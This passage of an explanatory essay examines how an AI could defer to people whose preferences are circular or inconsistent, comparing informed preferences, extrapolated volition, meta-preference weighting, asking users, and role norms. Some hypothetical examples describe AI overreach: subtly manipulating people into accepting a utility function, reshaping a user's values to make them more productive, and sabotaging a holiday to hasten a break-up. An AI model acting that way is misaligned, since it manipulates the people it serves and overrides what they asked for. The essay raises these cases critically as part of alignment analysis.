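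A legitimate correction can still change a lot. Suppose Harriet wants the cheapest hotel, but her price list has the prices in reverse order. An AI that knows the real prices will disagree with her about every pair of hotels, but it will still be doing what she wants, which is to save money. If the AI also decided that a wiser Harriet wouldn't care about money, it would be much harder to say what it was deferring to.

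### Informed preferences

Harsanyi, who proved the theorem about weighted sums, thought that social decisions should depend on people's "true" preferences. In 1977 he defined these as the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Two years later the philosopher Richard Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and without anyone pressing values on them. Brandt considered a desire rational if it survived this process.

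Either method can remove a cycle that depends on a factual mistake. If the pizza owner prefers pineapple to sausage only because they think the sausage is a week old, the cycle ends when they learn it's fresh.

Without such a mistake, neither method determines which preference to drop. Harsanyi could say that a careful reasoner wouldn't have circular preferences, but that shows only that at least one of the three has to go. Brandt's procedure tests desires against facts, but the owner may already know all the facts about the three pizzas. The self-torturer is in the same position if he has tried all the settings in advance.

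Vivid information can also change a preference without showing that it was mistaken. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected in 1990 that someone who vividly pictures what goes on inside people as they eat may lose the desire to dine in company. An AI that cancelled that person's dinner plans for that reason would be following Brandt's procedure, but the person would have good reason to complain.

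Following people's informed preferences is easiest to describe as deference when the correction concerns only means, as with the price list. Harsanyi went further and excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, however well informed they were. An AI that followed his rule would refuse to hurt 49% of people even if the other 51% would like it to. Refusing may well be right, but the AI would not be deferring to the 51%.

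### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious correction for a very powerful AI. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

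The proposal extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI builds a model of each person's mind and predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had matured further alongside everyone else. It then acts where the predicted wishes agree. Nobody actually goes through this reflection, so the AI relies on its own forecast of people's considered views.

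Any of these changes might remove a cycle. The third is the most distinctive. In one example of it, Fred decides to murder Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so it leaves the murder out of his volition. Similarly, if the pizza owner liked pineapple for its novelty but wished they cared less about novelty, their preference for pineapple over sausage might disappear.

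A cycle could also survive all four changes, and the proposal could then cope with it only by having the AI not decide. Such a cycle would presumably count as what Yudkowsky calls muddle, which covers self-contradiction and cases where a person would complain whatever they got. Muddle weakens a wish's influence on the AI. When there is too much muddle or unpredictability, the AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself or shut down.

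For groups, agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In the same document, Yudkowsky says he already regards these rules as optional. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, has the AI act to the extent that most people's extrapolated preferences would predictably agree.

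If "most" meant more than half, the majority cycle would return whenever the 100 people kept their rankings after reflection. Requiring more than two-thirds would break the cycle, but it also does that for people's ordinary preferences, so extrapolation helps only if it changes their rankings.

Yudkowsky distinguishes extrapolations by distance. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, they would agree only after extended education and argument. At a long distance, their present self wouldn't understand the result. He says people helping one another shouldn't go beyond the point where a friend would readily agree, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But he doesn't hold the AI to this limit, and treats Fred's change of heart about Steve as a medium-distance case.

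Handing Fred box B is deference in an ordinary sense. At a medium distance, the AI overrides something Fred now wants because of something else he now wants, such as to be free of hatred. At a long distance, it could override every preference he has, and the result would be connected to him only in that the calculation started from his mind. Yudkowsky considered adding a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it, and so would have something like Harriet's off switch, to use once. He was undecided, partly because people in 1800 might have vetoed much of what happened by 2000, including changes that now seem clearly good.

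### Meta-preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, proposed using meta-preferences to build a utility function for one person at one time. Leaving out some refinements, his procedure has four steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences. Each one compares two situations that differ in a single respect, such as being rich or poor. The AI looks for them in the person's own mental models, using short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to sway the answer.
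2. Give each partial preference a weight for how strong it is, with less weight for very unfamiliar situations.
3. Raise or lower these weights according to the person's meta-preferences.
4. Extend the partial preferences to all situations and add them up.

The cycle disappears at the last step, because a sum of scores can't be circular. Say that the pizza owner prefers sausage to plain with a weight of 4, plain to pineapple with a weight of 3, and pineapple to sausage with a weight of 1. In a simple version of the addition, each preference adds its weight to one pizza's score and subtracts it from the other's. Now suppose the owner wishes they were less tempted by meat, and this reduces the first weight from 4 to 1. The scores are:

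| Pizza | Before the meta-preference | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Plain | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Pineapple | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The robot now serves plain instead of sausage. Apart from a factor of three, these are the HodgeRank scores for the same weights, so it is the addition that removes the cycle, while the meta-preference influences which ordering results. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through Armstrong's own procedure for a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and reports that doing so led to a cleaner way to combine them.

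Without reweighting, HodgeRank could never put an intermediate setting first for the self-torturer. But suppose he wishes he could resist the money after setting 15, and this cuts the weight of each later step to a tenth of the others. HodgeRank then puts 15 first. The rest of the ranking is still poor, since it places setting 900 above 0, so an AI using it would have to be sure that 15 was available.

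Armstrong's procedure stays closer to the person's present preferences than Yudkowsky's does. It removes preferences that depend on false beliefs, but the resulting utility function still reflects any selfishness or bigotry in the person. It holds people to a philosopher's ideal only if they already have a strong meta-preference for that. Since every input is something the person now prefers, the result can reasonably be called deference, even where it overrides particular choices.

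Armstrong expects that people will almost inevitably disagree when an AI tells them what they really prefer, often because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving them in building the utility function. He also raises the possibility of the AI subtly manipulating people into accepting the result if it seems safe. The human's preferences would then match the AI's only because the human had deferred to the AI.

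### Cycles further up

Meta-preferences can also be circular. Harriet might want price to matter more than comfort when she chooses a hotel, comfort to matter more than being near her sister, and being near her sister to matter more than price. If each consideration favours a different hotel, Robbie can't work out from her meta-preferences which one to book. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, object that taking meta-preferences into account naively just moves the conflict up a level. They expect there to be many, possibly infinitely many, stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences.

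Armstrong deals with part of this by putting meta-preferences in layers, so that each one can refer only to those below it. But the top layer may still contain a cycle, which the AI then has to remove by adding weights, as it did for the pizzas.

Some meta-preferences don't fit into layers because they refer to themselves. A wish for simple values is itself simple, so it seems to give itself extra weight. Suppose its weight starts at 1, and it raises the weight of every simple meta-preference by its own final weight, w. Then w = 1 + w, which is impossible. A wish for complex values is also simple, so it lowers its own weight. If it lowers weights in the same way, then w = 1 − w, so its final weight is one-half. Armstrong lists self-reference among the unsolved problems of his approach.

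### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Harsanyi's definition assumes that removing a person's errors would reveal their true preferences. In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this assumption in the work of behavioural economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and his colleagues call this "preference purification". They say it pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this inner agent exists.

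One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who tends to take whichever of cake or fruit is at the front. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer might still find cake more appealing when it is in front of them, without any false belief or faulty inference. A better reasoner therefore need not have a fixed preference between the two. People can use correct reasoning to work out how to get what they want, but it need not determine whether they want cake.

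If this is right, an AI that removes all of someone's errors may be left with preferences that still depend on how the options are displayed or still form a cycle. It would then need a further standard to resolve these inconsistencies. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about corrected preferences and meta-preferences. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, and a preference ordering does not specify this.

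The critique doesn't apply to the case of Fred's diamond, because Fred simply has a false belief about the boxes. It's a serious problem for Harsanyi, and for Yudkowsky to the extent that he needs people's volitions to be consistent, though he at least plans for failure. Armstrong avoids it by saying that his utility function is constructed, not discovered. But a different construction might have produced a different function. Armstrong acknowledges this and hopes that it won't matter much, as long as every version avoids disaster.

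### The order of reflection

Even if reflection always ends in consistent preferences, it may not always end in the same ones. Suppose the pizza owner considers their three preferences one at a time, keeps the first two and drops the third because it conflicts with them. They could consider the preferences in six different orders, and each pizza ends up as the favourite in two of those. Whichever order they used, the owner would be consistent afterwards and might be sure they had found out what they really wanted.

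The problem is worse when reflection includes new experiences. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 against the idea that a fully informed person could sample every life open to them and then compare them. Living one life changes how a person responds to the next, so the comparison could depend on which life came first.

*Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"* (Trott, 2024) proposes a simple version of extrapolation for a single person. The AI's goal, in plain English, is to do what that person would have wanted after careful consideration. A reader replied with a long list of objections from other forum writers. One is that a person's mood and the order in which they hear arguments could determine which arguments they come to trust. Another is that there is no standard way to make a person more intelligent, so the designers' choice of method would influence the answer.

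A second reader agreed that extrapolation couldn't produce a single best answer, but thought it could still produce a very good one, since there are many futures that people would love. Yudkowsky says something similar about the possibility of several self-consistent endpoints. This is a reasonable defence of the outcome, but choosing among the endpoints still isn't deference. Whoever chooses the order of reflection also chooses Harriet's hotel if one order leads her to the seaside and another leads her to her sister.

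An AI could defer only where every reasonable order of reflection leads to the same preference. For the pizza owner, this puts the burnt pizza last and leaves the other three unranked, as some of the partial rankings did.

### Pointing out the cycle and asking

An AI could show people the inconsistency in their preferences and let them decide what to do about it, instead of predicting what they would think on reflection. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested something close to this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The options were six standard rules, including transitivity, and contrary rules to check whether people would endorse anything they were shown. Their answers could affect their pay. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they saw the conflict and could change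 the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

Most participants endorsed the standard rules, and far fewer endorsed the contrary ones. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices more often than they gave up the rule, though some changed neither. Many people therefore seem to regard breaking these rules as a mistake by their own standards.

Earlier evidence was less encouraging. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against a version of expected utility theory's independence axiom, and most of those who had violated the axiom continued to violate it. Transitivity is probably easier to accept, and Tversky's students were almost certain that their own preferences were already transitive. But transitivity was only one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's six rules, so their overall result is limited evidence about how people would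 respond to a cycle in their preferences.

The experiment gives an AI a good reason to ask, because people will often repair the inconsistency themselves. It doesn't show that people had the repaired preferences all along, which Infante and his colleagues deny. People may have formed them only when asked. This matters less for an AI that asks than for one that predicts, because a preference Harriet has just formed is still hers, and Robbie can satisfy ordinary pairwise deference by following it.

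### When the question creates the answer

The danger is that the AI may shape the preference it then defers to. Suppose the pizza robot points out the cycle and asks the owner whether one of the preferences was a mistake, and the owner, feeling a little foolish, agrees. The owner's corrected ranking is consistent whichever preference the robot asks about, but the robot's choice of question determines which pizza it serves. If it asks about pineapple over sausage, it serves sausage. If it asks about sausage over plain, it serves plain, and if it asks about plain over pineapple, it serves pineapple.

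*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that asking people about their preferences helps to form them. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happens most when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain, which may be true of many people who give circular answers. If so, a single question could permanently settle the owner's preference, and the owner's later answers would seem to confirm that the robot had asked the right question.

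Kulveit and Hadshar explain why a capable AI might do this without anyone intending it to. They describe a person as a set of parts with different goals, plus a process that turns those goals into decisions. An AI that aims at the decisions, or at the person's approval, may learn how the process works and then change it. In their example, someone asks an assistant to make them more productive. The assistant works out that they would spend more time at work if they stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art, so it tries to make them stop caring about these things.

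Deferring to the preferences a user would have after reflection can conflict with what they asked for. Suppose a user asks an assistant to suggest a romantic holiday. The assistant concludes from its simulations that the user would, after enough reflection, leave their partner, so it books somewhere horrible to speed up the break-up. This is a small version of extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what people would want after reflection. The assistant might be right about what the user would eventually want, but the user asked for a nice holiday, and nobody asked them whether they wanted their relationship to end.

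As a precaution, the robot could show the owner all three preferences at once, without suggesting which is wrong, and offer the choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had, including leaving things as they are. It could also ask again on another day, in a different order, and treat the answer as a correction only if it stays the same. Armstrong would restrict the AI to brief questions and remove any incentive for it to influence the answers. These measures are better at preventing deliberate steering than accidental influence, since giving the first answer may change what the owner wants before they give the second.

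Kanwal and Tran think an AI can't avoid having some influence on people's preferences, so they would judge it by how it changes those preferences over time. They want the changes to be ones that people endorse on reflection, with limits on manipulation. This is a sensible safeguard, but it's circular as a definition of deference unless someone can say which reflections count. An AI that has been talking to a person for years will have influenced that person's reflections too.

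### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues, more radically, that preferences are the wrong target. Because a person's preferences change and conflict across contexts, it proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles. A system with a narrow job would follow the criteria for that job, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards, which could differ from those of other systems.

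The pizza robot might follow the standards of a good waiter. It would bring what the owner ordered, mention that the owner had already sent the same pizza back, and refuse to let a seller keep charging the owner one cent per swap. None of this requires ranking the three pizzas, so the robot can leave the owner's cyclic preferences as they are.

Norms can conflict too. On the seller's first swap, doing what the owner asks may conflict with protecting their money, and someone has to decide which norm takes priority. If the 100 people had to choose among three sets of norms instead of three policies, their majority preferences could form the same cycle. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours seeking agreement over adding up preferences, which avoids the cycle if there is a standard that everybody can accept.

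Wang makes a different objection, that even consistent norms can leave an AI with a hard choice like that of Sartre's student. Experts might agree completely about which values matter in a role and still find that no exact set of weights for those values is correct. Wang concludes that this blocks the proposal. He adds that alternatives to preference data tend to depend more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

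"Blocked" seems too strong. A gap in the norms doesn't trap the AI in a circle, and many roles have norms for what to do when the usual criteria don't settle the matter. A doctor who can't rank two treatments, for example, explains both and lets the patient choose. Wang's objection is stronger for something like a self-driving car, which has no time to ask.

An AI that follows role norms doesn't defer to preferences in general, and it may refuse a request even when the person is informed, consistent and sure. But the norms can let the person decide particular matters. A good waiter lets the customer choose the topping, and doesn't need to predict what the customer would order after years of reflection.
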